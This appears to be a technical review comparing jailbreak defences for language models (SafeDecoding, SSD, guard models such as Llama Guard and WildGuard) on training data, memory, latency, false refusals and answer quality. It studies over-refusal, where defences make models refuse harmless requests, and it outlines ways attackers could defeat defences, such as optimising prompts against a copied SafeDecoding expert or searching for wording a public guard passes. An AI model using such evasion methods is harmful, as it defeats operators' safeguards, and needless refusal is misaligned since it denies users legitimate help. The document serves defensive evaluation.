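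Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including errors by the judges and genuine robustness. The models may also be refusing prompts that look like well-known jailbreaks, whatever they ask for. If so, the low rate of unsafe replies would not last, because attackers would drop the familiar wrapper. MLCommons keeps its attack prompts private, partly to stop developers from tuning their models to the test, but the techniques behind them are public.

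Bayoumi and colleagues also cite earlier work, including *The Attacker Moves Second* by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, in which adaptive attackers defeated defences that had looked strong on fixed benchmarks. There is no obvious reason to expect either approach to be an exception, but guards have faced some adaptive attacks. TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming all ran with the guard in place in *SoK*. Xu and colleagues, and Wang, Zhu and Cheng, tested decoding defences with attacks that had no chance to adapt to them. WildGuard's 3% against TAP therefore comes from a harder test than SafeDecoding's 4% against PAIR.

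An attacker could build a copy of SafeDecoding, because its code is public and a similar expert is quick to train, and then optimise a prompt against both models at once. Instead of a reply that starts with "Sure", the attacker could also aim for one that apologises for something trivial and then complies. Guanaco produced such a reply without any attacker aiming for it.

Beating a public guard would take a similar effort, because the attacker could download it and search for wording that the guard allows and the target still answers. Operators can make both searches harder by training their own expert or guard and keeping it private. The attacker then can't use its gradients but can still keep trying, and X-Teaming got past nearly every guard using only conversation.

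## What each approach costs in data, training and computing

SafeDecoding takes far less data to build than a guard model and can run in far less memory. But most operators can download a guard that is already trained and keep it when they change the target model. Which approach needs fewer resources therefore depends on how many models an operator runs, how long the prompts are and how often the rules change.

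### Training data

The figures for the four guards come from the papers that introduced them.

| Defence | What someone has to train | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | A LoRA expert, normally one per target | At most 72 harmful requests with refusals |
| Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD) | A chat model with 1.1 billion parameters | Safety examples and ordinary examples, number not stated |
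| ReasoningGuard | Nothing | None |
| Llama Guard | A 7-billion-parameter model | 13,997 labelled prompts and replies, a quarter of them kept for testing |
| WildGuard | A 7-billion-parameter model | 86,759 labelled prompts and prompt-reply pairs |
| GuardReasoner | Models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters | About 127,000 examples with 460,000 reasoning steps |
| Qwen3Guard | Models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters | About 1.19 million labelled prompts and replies |

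Qwen3Guard's training set is about 16,500 times as large as SafeDecoding's, but the two sets serve different purposes. SafeDecoding's examples only strengthen a tendency to refuse that the developer has already trained into the target model. A guard model must be trained to tell harmful text from harmless text, which requires examples of both.

An operator often needs less data and training to use a guard model than to use SafeDecoding. A published guard needs no further training, while SafeDecoding requires the operator to collect refusals and train an expert model. The size of a guard's training set matters mainly to people who have to build one, for example for a language or specialist field that no published guard covers.

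Training is a weak reason to object to SafeDecoding, though the usual objection is that each target model needs its own expert. Xu and colleagues needed less than a minute to train each expert, so ten would take about ten minutes, and related models may be able to share a universal expert.

SafeDecoding is harder to apply to larger models. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared defences for reasoning models, they tested it only on the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters because they lacked the computing resources to test it on those with 14 and 32 billion. They ran ReasoningGuard, which needs no training, on all four.

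SSD avoids training a large expert, but the small expert it uses must share the target's vocabulary. To protect Llama-3.1-8B, Wang, Zhu and Cheng had to replace TinyLlama with a 1-billion-parameter model from the Llama 3 family. They also changed the two strength settings between targets that used the same expert, from 0.3 and 0.8 for Llama 2 to 0.45 and 2 for Vicuna, which had weaker defences of its own. Finding and testing such settings probably takes an operator longer than training the expert.

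### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter target

At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter target model take up 14 GB of graphics memory, and a guard model of the same size takes up another 14 GB. A 24 GB graphics card can hold the target alone, but not the 28 GB needed for both.

A LoRA expert reuses the target's weights and adds only a pair of small matrices to each large matrix it modifies. With rank r, the pair contains r × (inputs + outputs) numbers. Xu and colleagues used a rank of 16 but do not state which matrices they modified. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, and its attention matrices have 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, so two common choices would give:

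- Two attention matrices in each layer: 16 × 8,192 × 2 × 32, or about 8.4 million numbers, which take up 17 MB.
- All seven large matrices in each layer: about 40 million numbers, which take up 80 MB.

Even ten experts of the larger kind, for ten different targets, would take up only 0.8 GB.

The expert's working memory is larger than its weights. While a language model runs, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token in every layer. For Llama-2-7B, this cache uses 2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 0.5 MB, per token. The expert needs its own cache, about 2.1 GB for a 4,000-token prompt, which the software can delete after the second token of the reply. If the software cannot switch the LoRA weights on and off, the operator also has to load a complete second copy of the target, which cancels the memory saved by using LoRA.

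A guard can also be much smaller than 7 billion parameters. The smallest Qwen3Guard takes up about 1.2 GB at the same precision, less than the 2.2 GB that TinyLlama needs in SSD. An operator could also save memory by training the guard as a LoRA adapter on the target, because a classifier can share the target's weights just as an expert can. But that guard would work only with that target, so the operator would lose the main advantage of a separate guard.

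*AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) uses no second language model. Its detector reads the activations that the target model already produces while processing the prompt. The researchers train a small classifier for each layer at each of eight positions in the prompt, or 256 for a 32-layer model, and keep the best 16. Fifty small decision trees combine the outputs of these 16 with a measure of how strongly the target leans towards refusing. If the result exceeds a threshold, the software rejects the prompt.

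With this detector, PAIR attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 9% of the time instead of 14%, and prompts telling the model to ignore its instructions succeeded 18% of the time instead of 43%. Goren and colleagues count no extra passes through a language model for AlignTree, two for Llama Guard and ten for SmoothLLM. The small classifiers need very little computing compared with a language model. Like SafeDecoding's expert, they must be trained again for each target model.

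A guard's parameter count is only a rough guide to how much memory it uses. *SoK*, by Wang and colleagues, measured how much each guard added to peak memory use and converted the results to a scale from 0 for the heaviest to 1 for the lightest. Llama Guard scored about 0.7, WildGuard 0.41 and GuardReasoner 0, although all three have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The lightest methods added almost nothing, so these scores imply that WildGuard used about twice as much extra memory as Llama Guard, and GuardReasoner about three and a half times as much. The differences probably reflect the precision of the stored numbers and the memory that the serving software reserves in advance, both of which an operator can change.

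### Time per token

The table gives token time ratios, where a value below 1 means the model runs faster with the defence. The first three columns come from Wang, Zhu and Cheng, whose figures for SafeDecoding on the first two models match those of Xu and colleagues. The last two columns, for DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models, come from Wang, Zhang and colleagues.

| Defence | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | R1-Qwen-7B | R1-Llama-8B |
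|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| SSD | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.71 | – | – |
| ReasoningGuard | – | – | – | 1.05 | 1.09 |

SafeDecoding adds little computation because it uses the expert model for only two tokens. In Xu and colleagues' tests, having the target model check its own finished reply gave a ratio, by the same measure, of 1.18 on Vicuna and 1.45 on Llama 2.

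The reported comparison overstates the speed benefit of SSD as a defence, because the speed comes from speculative sampling, which an operator can use without any defence. Wang, Zhu and Cheng report a ratio of exactly 1.00 for a target that they fine-tuned for safety and ran without speculative sampling, so the baseline almost certainly did not use it either. They do not report a ratio for an undefended target with speculative sampling.

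A simple calculation shows where the speed comes from. Suppose each drafted token has a probability p of passing the check, and one step of the small model takes a fraction c of the time of one step of the large model. In each round, SSD drafts three tokens and produces 1 + p + p² tokens on average, because a replacement takes the place of the first rejected one. The token time ratio is then roughly:

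$$\frac{1 + 3c}{1 + p + p^2}$$

With p at 0.8, the ratio is 0.90 if c is 0.4 and 0.72 if c is 0.25. This would explain why SSD gains most on the 13-billion-parameter target, for which the small model's steps take relatively little computation. If the two models disagree more often and p drops to 0.4, the ratio rises to 1.12 with c at 0.25, so SSD slows the target down.

An operator who already uses drafting needs to know SSD's time divided by the time with ordinary drafting. If ordinary drafting had a ratio of 0.60 on Llama-2-13B, SSD's 0.71 would mean an 18% slowdown. SSD could also be faster than ordinary drafting, because it checks drafts against a mixture that includes the small model's own probabilities, so more of them should pass. Finding out would require a test that times SSD against ordinary drafting.

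The ratio can also miss added computation. A filter that uses GPT-2 to detect unnatural prompts can only add work, but it had a ratio of 0.88 in Xu and colleagues' tests, probably because it returns stock refusals instantly. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues let all ten of ReasoningGuard's sampled continuations run to the end, the system generated 3,634 tokens per request, compared with 1,019 for the undefended model, but the ratio was only 1.10. The standard version, which cuts the samples short, generated 791 tokens and had a ratio of 1.09.

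### Reading the prompt twice

SafeDecoding's ratio can also obscure extra computation that grows with the length of the prompt. The following derivation is based on how these models work and uses invented speeds, not measured ones.

Before a model writes its first token, it has to read the whole prompt and fill its cache of keys and values. In each layer, it computes the key for token i by multiplying the token's hidden state h by a matrix of weights W. LoRA adds the product of two small matrices, B and A, to W. If the expert modifies that matrix, the two keys are:

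$$k_i = W h_i, \qquad k'_i = (W + BA)\,h'_i$$

Even if the expert modifies only other matrices, its hidden states h′ differ from the target's in every layer after the first modified one. The expert therefore can't use the target's cache from about that layer on and has to process the prompt separately.

Let the prompt have n tokens and the reply L tokens, and let r and w be the times to read and to write one token. The undefended target needs nr + Lw. The expert adds nr for reading the prompt, which also gives its probabilities for the first token, and about one w for the second token. If the two models run one after the other, the ratio of the total times is:

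$$1 + \frac{nr + w}{nr + Lw}$$

Suppose reading takes 0.2 milliseconds per token and writing takes 20:

| Prompt (tokens) | Reply (tokens) | Time without defence (s) | Added by the expert (s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 6.02 | 0.04 | 1.01 |
| 8,000 | 300 | 7.60 | 1.62 | 1.21 |
| 8,000 | 20 | 2.00 | 1.62 | 1.81 |

The longer prompts could be contracts that a user wants summarised or classified. Almost all of the added time comes before the first word appears, so the user would wait about 3.2 seconds for that word instead of 1.6. Running both models at once would hide the delay, but it would mean paying for a second graphics card.

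A published ratio may not capture this, because the definition that Xu and colleagues give, and that later papers copy, mentions only the time to generate tokens. If that excludes the time to read the prompt, the ratio is about 1.003 for any 300-token reply, regardless of prompt length. If it includes that time, the average still depends on the test prompts, and AdvBench requests are typically a single sentence.

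A successful defence can also raise the ratio while reducing the total response time. For example, if a 100-token jailbreak gets a 300-token harmful reply from the undefended model and a 60-token refusal from the defended one, the total time falls from 6.02 to 1.26 seconds. But the time per token rises by about 5%, because the fixed overhead is spread over fewer tokens.

The ratios of 1.09 and 1.10 on reasoning models are higher than the derivation implies. With a 100-token prompt and a 1,000-token reply, the expert should add only about 0.2%. The software may have kept the LoRA weights attached for the whole reply, which would slow down every token. If so, a better implementation could remove most of the measured slowdown.

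A prompt guard, like the expert, has to read the prompt. A guard with 7 billion parameters would take about as long as the expert, plus the time to read its policy text, though the software can do that reading in advance and store the result. A guard with 0.6 billion parameters would need roughly a twelfth of the computing. Compared with a guard of the same size, SafeDecoding therefore saves memory but hardly any computing.

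### How much delay guards add

Wang and colleagues measured the delay that guards added to complete responses on Nvidia H800 graphics cards. On harmless prompts, Llama Guard, SelfDefend and Prompt Guard added almost nothing, and most of the others added no more than half a second. GuardReasoner was among the slowest. According to the paper's text, the version that checks prompts was the slowest of all, but the version that checks replies comes last in the paper's chart of scores.

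At 20 milliseconds per token, GuardReasoner would need 5.2 seconds to write the roughly 260 tokens of each check, nearly as long as the 300-token reply in the example above would take. It had lower attack success rates in *SoK*, but many chat services would not accept this delay for every message. They could reserve it for prompts that a faster guard flags as doubtful.

Checking the prompt was always faster than checking the reply with the same guard. Some prompt guards made the whole system faster on jailbreak prompts, because the target model didn't write replies to the prompts they blocked. This saving is small on most services, where nearly all requests are harmless and the check adds time to every request.

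No study in this comparison measured SafeDecoding and a trained guard on the same hardware, so their delays can only be compared roughly. On a 6-second reply, SafeDecoding's ratios of 1.03 and 1.07 mean an extra 0.18 and 0.42 seconds, while most guards added half a second or less. Speed is therefore a poor reason to choose between SafeDecoding and a fast prompt guard, though it is a good reason to avoid guards that reason at length or withhold the reply until it is finished. In the 6-second example, a guard that withholds the reply might need only 0.08 seconds to read it and the prompt, but the user would see nothing for the first 6 seconds.

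### Fitting a defence into a service

A guard is easier to install because it can run as a separate service, on its own machine if necessary, that receives text and returns a verdict. The software that runs the target model doesn't have to change. The operator does have to decide whether to allow or block all text when the guard fails to respond, since allowing it removes the protection and blocking it takes the service down.

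SafeDecoding has to run inside the software that serves the target model. For each token, that software must run two versions of the model on the same request, compare their ranked lists, choose one token and add it to both caches. Many serving programs let developers adjust a model's logits before each token is chosen, but SafeDecoding needs more access than that. It cannot run on a hosted service that returns only text.

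The expert is harder to run when a busy service batches requests, generating tokens for many users at once to use a graphics card efficiently. At any moment, only a few of those replies will be at their first or second token and need the expert. Software that can apply different LoRA weights to different requests in one batch can handle this with little extra computation, because all the requests share the main model's weights. Other software has to run the expert separately while the other users wait.

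SSD is even more awkward, because each user's reply advances by a different number of tokens in each round. Drafting also helps most when the graphics card has spare capacity, so a ratio measured on one request at a time could be better than a busy service would achieve.

SafeDecoding works well with streaming because the service can show each word as the model generates it. A prompt guard also allows streaming, but only after it has checked the prompt. The operator can shorten this wait by starting both models together, as SelfDefend does, and holding back the target model's first words until the guard has finished.

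### When the target or the policy changes

A guard model still works when the operator replaces the target model, although the operator should check the guard's threshold again if the new model writes differently, for example with a visible chain of thought. With SafeDecoding, the operator has to collect new refusals, train a new expert and repeat the safety and over-refusal tests. Someone who runs one model at home for a year would do that testing once, but a provider that updates its model every few months would have to repeat it with each update.

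Guards are easier to adapt when a policy changes, because SafeDecoding has no written policy to edit. Adding refusals for a new category to the expert model's training set might make the system stricter, but making it more permissive is harder. If a security-testing company removed hacking requests from the training set, the expert would probably still refuse them, because it starts as a copy of the target model, which already refuses them. The company would have to retrain the target, or choose a more permissive one and leave the rules to a guard.

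Guards need more upkeep than SafeDecoding as new jailbreaks appear. SafeDecoding's expert model needs no examples of attacks, so a new jailbreak does not automatically make its training data out of date. A guard may need new examples and further training, as DARWIN-Guard did. A guard's publisher can do that work for all operators, but they then depend on the publisher to keep doing it.

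## Refused harmless requests and loss of answer quality

Apart from adding delay, a guard model harms ordinary users mainly by replacing whole answers with refusals, so counting the harmless requests it refuses measures most of the harm. A decoding defence can also make answers more apologetic or less accurate when the model doesn't refuse, so answer quality needs to be tested too.

### False refusals with decoding defences

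The usual test of over-refusal is XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as asking how to kill someone in a video game. Wang, Zhu and Cheng used it in 2025 to retest SafeDecoding alongside their own method, SSD, on Llama-2-7B. They counted refusals with a model judge and by matching refusal phrases. The last row of the table is Llama-2-7B itself after extra training to break off harmful answers.

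| Defence | Refused, model judge (%) | Refused, phrase matching (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 26.8 |
| SafeDecoding | 28.4 | 65.6 |
| SSD | 20.8 | 30.4 |
| Fine-tuned target | 29.6 | 49.2 |

By the judge's count, SafeDecoding caused 21 more refusals in 250 prompts, and SSD caused two more. By phrase matching, the increase for SafeDecoding was 97. At least 93 of SafeDecoding's replies must have contained a refusal phrase but still been judged to answer the question. Wang, Zhu and Cheng do not explain the gap, but SafeDecoding steers only the first two tokens, so a reply can start with an apology and then answer the question. A needless apology does much less harm than a refusal. Lee and colleagues counted 393 refused exam questions by keyword, and some of those replies may also have been answers that started with an apology.

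Phrase matching can also make a defence look better than it is. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), a paper on models that revise a whole passage several times, warns that a drop in stock refusal openings can overstate the drop in actual refusals.

Even without a defense, the false refusal rate varies between studies. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 40% for Llama-2-7B on XSTest. Adding Llama 2's default safety prompt raised it to 91%, so a few sentences of instructions can cause more false refusals than SafeDecoding did.

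SSD's good result on Llama 2 did not carry over to Llama 3. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested SSD on three newer models, using WildGuard to identify refusals. On Llama-3-8B, SSD raised XSTest refusals from 5.2% to 49.6%. On Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, the rate changed by about one percentage point. The researchers were comparing SSD with their own method and used SSD's recommended settings. Wang, Zhu and Cheng had varied SSD's strength between targets, so an unsuitable setting may explain the Llama 3 result. An operator would need to check for this before using SSD on a new model.

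### Maths problems and general quality

Wang, Zhu and Cheng also tested the defences on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Target | No defence (%) | SafeDecoding (%) | SSD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 15.9 | 14.6 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 32.3 | 31.5 | 26.5 |
| Vicuna | 24.6 | 15.5 | 22.4 |

SafeDecoding's effect on the quality of Vicuna's answers looks negligible, small or severe depending on the test. Vicuna lost more than a third of its score on one test, whereas Xu and colleagues had earlier found a loss of only 1% on MT-Bench. On Just-Eval, which rates several qualities of a reply from 1 to 5, Vicuna's helpfulness score fell from 4.12 to 3.95, while its clarity and factuality scores rose slightly.

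MT-Bench and Just-Eval use a model judge to rate mostly open-ended replies, and a reply that begins differently can be just as good. But a maths problem has one correct answer, and a change in the opening can affect every later step. If a reply begins "The answer is", for example, the model has to produce a number before doing any working. Nobody has tested whether this happened with Vicuna.

The GSM8K figures also don't show how many problems the models solved. Wang, Zhu and Cheng say they used ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a reply shares with a reference solution, so a wrong solution with similar wording can score higher than a correct one worded differently. The drop in Vicuna's score does show that SafeDecoding changed its replies a great deal.

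SSD cut Llama-2-13B's score by 5.8 points, more than SafeDecoding did. SSD's method of detecting disagreement seems to have only partly kept TinyLlama's weakness at maths out of the replies.

Si and colleagues tested a wider range of qualities. They compared eight methods that steer a model without training it, including the contrastive decoding method ROSE. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B.

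| Test | No defence | ROSE |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, score from 1 to 10 | 7.50 | 7.81 |
| MMLU, exam questions answered correctly | 45.4% | 28.5% |
| BBQ, questions that invite stereotypes, answered correctly | 83.7% | 68.6% |
| TruthfulQA, questions about common misconceptions, answered correctly | 30.7% | 44.8% |
| Plain harmful requests refused | 90.5% | 83.0% |
| GCG attacks that succeeded | 58.0% | 14.0% |

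Si and colleagues conclude that methods acting on the output generally have little effect on usefulness. This model's MT-Bench score with ROSE supports that conclusion, but its MMLU score does not, because it fell close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. ROSE also lowered the MMLU score of Llama 3.1 70B from 63.8% to 48.8%, while Mistral-7B lost only about three points.

The question format may account for part of the loss. Llama-2-7B scored 23.7% without any defence, no better than guessing, so some models apparently struggled to answer in the expected form. ROSE also changes every token, unlike SafeDecoding, so its losses are weak evidence of how SafeDecoding would do on the same tests. But they show that a good MT-Bench score is not enough evidence that a decoding defence preserves a model's knowledge.

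### False alarms from guard models

In *SoK*, Wang and colleagues tested guards on 805 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval and 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench that look harmful. SelfDefend, which uses a language model to look for harmful parts of the request, flagged the most OR-Bench prompts (22.1%), while GradientCuff flagged the most AlpacaEval instructions (8.3%).

The paper shows most of the other rates only in a chart, but it also converts the OR-Bench results to a scale on which SelfDefend scores 0 and the best method scores 1. If the best method flagged almost nothing, the scores imply roughly these false positive rates:

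| Guard | Checking prompts (%) | Checking replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 5 | 1 |
| WildGuard | 12 | 2 |
| GuardReasoner | 10 | 2 |

Each guard flagged about five times as many harmless requests when it checked only the prompt as when it also checked the reply. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the context the reply adds.

These rates leave out the target model's own refusals, which users also encounter. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts a harmless prompt as refused if either the guard or the target stopped it. The undefended target refused 8% of 100 harmless prompts. With an 8-billion-parameter guard, the refusal rate was 26% on those prompts and 35% on 400 OR-Bench prompts.

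The best recent guards do much better on XSTest. ARBITER, Islam and colleagues' guard, flagged 4.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Adding it to the Llama-2-7B that Wang, Zhu and Cheng tested would have raised false refusals from 20.0% to at most 24.8%, whereas SafeDecoding raised them to 28.4%. In the SafeSpec experiments, however, the smallest Qwen3Guard caused more XSTest refusals than SafeDecoding on both models. Neither approach consistently refuses fewer harmless requests, and the result depends heavily on which guard the operator picks.

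A guard can also look too strict in one test and too lax in another. *TRACE* (2026), which compares 18 guards, found that the ShieldGemma models blocked safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. In the DARWIN-Guard comparison, however, ShieldGemma missed nearly half of the harmful prompts.

Ordinary test questions are a poor measure of over-refusal. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defences refused fewer than 1% of standard science, maths and coding problems but raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points.

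### Eleven defences on six models

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals, accuracy and cost for eleven defences on six open-weight models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. Llama Guard, which checked the finished replies, was the only model trained specifically as a guard. Most of the other defences add instructions, alter the prompt or have the target model check itself. None changes next-token probabilities, so the study does not show how SafeDecoding compares with a guard model.

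Llama Guard had almost no effect on refusals. On harmless XSTest prompts, full refusals rose from 8.0% to 8.4% on Qwen2 and from 0.4% to 0.8% on Mistral, and fell from 6.4% to 5.2% on Gemma. A guard that only blocks replies cannot make a model refuse less, so differences of about one percentage point are probably noise. But Llama Guard also stopped very few unsafe XSTest prompts. The share that got through fell from 28.0% to 25.5% on Mistral and from 15.0% to 14.0% on Qwen2, and rose slightly on two other models.

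Llama Guard's effect on accuracy varied sharply by subject. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first without Llama Guard and then with it. The last three columns come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

| Target | GSM8K | Health | Law | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81 → 81 | 53 → 15 | 31 → 9 | 48 → 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 55 → 55 | 42 → 14 | 24 → 9 | 26 → 26 |
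| Qwen2-7B | 80 → 80 | 49 → 15 | 31 → 10 | 56 → 56 |

Maths scores were unaffected, but health and law scores fell almost to the level of guessing. The guard may have blocked these answers as medical and legal advice, although the original Llama Guard has no category for such advice and only later versions do. A scoring problem may also explain the low scores, because two of the prompt-based defences also lowered Llama's law score to 9%. Zhang and colleagues do not establish the cause. Anyone running a medical or legal service should test a guard on questions from that field before using it.

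The timings support the earlier point that reading text takes much less compute than writing it. On Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Guard raised the number of input tokens per request from 67 to 789, but the average time barely changed, from 12.48 to 12.41 seconds. On the four other models with figures, it added between 0.5% and 2.4% to the average time. Zhang and colleagues name Llama Guard and SmoothLLM as the two most resource-intensive defences, but SmoothLLM took 75 seconds on the same model because it generates several replies. Llama Guard's extra input matters mainly to operators who pay by the token.

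One of the study's recommendations conflicts with its own data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model scores as unlikely, is often the safest default for a general-purpose assistant. The filter left GSM8K scores unchanged, but it led to full refusals of 43% to 45% of everyday questions from the Open Assistant collection, compared with 3% or less without a defence.

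### A million requests

Most of a guard model's alarms can be false when harmful requests are rare. If a service receives a million requests and 0.1% of them are harmful, a guard that flags 1% of the harmless ones raises 9,990 false alarms and at most 1,000 true ones.

In this example, raising the guard's recall from 90% to 100% would stop 100 more harmful requests, while halving its false positive rate would let through 4,995 more harmless ones. Which improvement matters more depends on how serious the harm is. An operator might accept thousands of false alarms to stop one request for help with biological weapons, but not to stop a request for a rude joke.

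The example's 1% false positive rate is realistic for an older guard on ordinary requests. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard flagged 11 of the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, or 1.4%. At that rate, the guard in the example would raise about 13,700 false alarms. A guard that catches 90% of harmful requests would need a false positive rate below 0.09% for true alarms to outnumber false ones. A test with 805 prompts is too small to confirm such a rate, because a guard that met it would usually flag one prompt or none.

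By the same arithmetic, a decoding defence such as SafeDecoding would cause 9,990 wrongful refusals if it turned 1% of harmless replies into refusals. No study has measured false refusals for both approaches on the same sample of real traffic.

### Correcting refusals during decoding

SafeDecoding relies on refusal words remaining among the likely tokens during a jailbreak. Qi, Lyu and colleagues found that when a model wrongly refuses a harmless request, words that begin an answer also remain among the candidates. When they asked Qwen3-8B how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, the most likely first token was "I", at 60.8%, which led to a refusal. "Sure" ranked fifth, at 0.4%.

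Their method, adaptive contrastive decoding, runs the target model twice for each of the first few tokens, once normally and once with the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!". With z for the normal logits and z* for the logits under that prompt, the software computes:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{softmax}(z^{*} - z), \qquad \tilde{P}(x) = p^{*}(x) \pm 4.5\,\Delta(x)$$

Here p* is the probability under the refusal prompt, and Δ is largest for the tokens that the prompt makes more likely, which are mostly refusal words. The software adds Δ if the normal model already seems determined to refuse, and subtracts it otherwise. With the paper's settings, the normal model has to meet two conditions for the software to add Δ:

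- Its most likely token is the same as under the refusal prompt.
- Its probability for that token is at least 90% of the probability under the refusal prompt.

Suppose the refusal prompt gives "I" a probability of 99%. In the Call of Duty example, both runs favour "I", but its probability in the normal run is 60.8%, well below the required 89.1%, so the software subtracts Δ and the model answers. If a request for bomb-making instructions gave "I" a probability of 97% in the normal run, the software would add Δ and the model would refuse.

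Across three test sets, false refusals fell from 32.6% to 16.6% on Llama-3-8B, from 41.2% to 33.0% on Gemma-2-9B and from 14.8% to 7.9% on Qwen3-8B. The models still refused over 99% of harmful requests on average, and each token took 2% to 5% longer to generate.

Those harmful requests did not use jailbreaks, which could be a serious problem for adaptive contrastive decoding. A successful jailbreak makes "Sure" the normal model's first choice, while the model given the refusal prompt still favours "I". The software would treat this as over-refusal and lower the probability of refusal words, which would help the attacker. SSD treats the same kind of disagreement as a sign of attack and steers the model towards refusing. An operator using adaptive contrastive decoding would need another defence to catch jailbreaks first, a combination that Qi, Lyu and colleagues did not test.

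*Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (Shen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) applies SafeDecoding's formula only when the target model and a small expert model keep disagreeing. At each token, the method adds half the total difference between the two models' probabilities to a running total that decays over time. It steers the next token only when the running total reaches a threshold, then resets the total.

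In the earlier question about killing a frozen program, the target gives "Sure" a probability of 0.80 and "Sorry" 0.05, while the expert gives them 0.60 and 0.30. Counting all other tokens as one, the disagreement is 0.25. In the jailbreak example, where the expert gives "Sure" 0.10 and "Sorry" 0.75, it is 0.70. If the running total is halved at each step before the new disagreement is added, and the threshold is 0.6, the jailbreak triggers steering at the first token. The harmless question never triggers it, even if the disagreement stays at 0.25, because the total never exceeds 0.5.

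The strength, α, also stays below 1, which removes the extrapolation that made SafeDecoding refuse the frozen-program question. The target model rates the prompt's risk before replying, and the software sets α to 0.9 for a high rating and 0.1 for a low one. The model refuses the example jailbreak at 0.9 but complies at 0.1. The method therefore depends on the target rating a jailbreak as high-risk, which a good disguise is designed to prevent.

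### Tuning a guard

An operator can reduce a guard's false alarms without retraining it by raising the score threshold for flagging a request. One way to choose the threshold is to score a large sample of the service's own harmless requests. To flag 0.1% of 100,000 harmless requests, for example, the operator would set the threshold just below the 100th-highest score. The operator should then measure how many known jailbreaks the guard still catches.

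A single threshold for all content is often too coarse. *PGuard* (2026), a guard from Alibaba that reads the target model's internal states, has a separate threshold for each category of harm, with different values for prompts and replies. With these, a forum for crime writers could allow violent text and still be strict about weapons instructions. The detector in *Beyond the Prompt* combines its scores for the prompt and the reply and applies one threshold to the combined score. With this detector, the XSTest refusal rate was 15.6%, compared with 12.2% for the undefended model.

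A second check can also remove false alarms. *PGuard* can score all traffic with little compute and pass only flagged content to a slower reasoning guard. In the example with a million requests, suppose the first check flags 900 harmful and 9,990 harmless requests. If the second guard confirms 90% of the harmful requests and clears 90% of the harmless ones, 810 true and 999 false alarms remain, and the slower guard processes only about 1.1% of the traffic. Real guards tend to make mistakes on the same prompts, so the second check would probably clear fewer than 90% of the false alarms.
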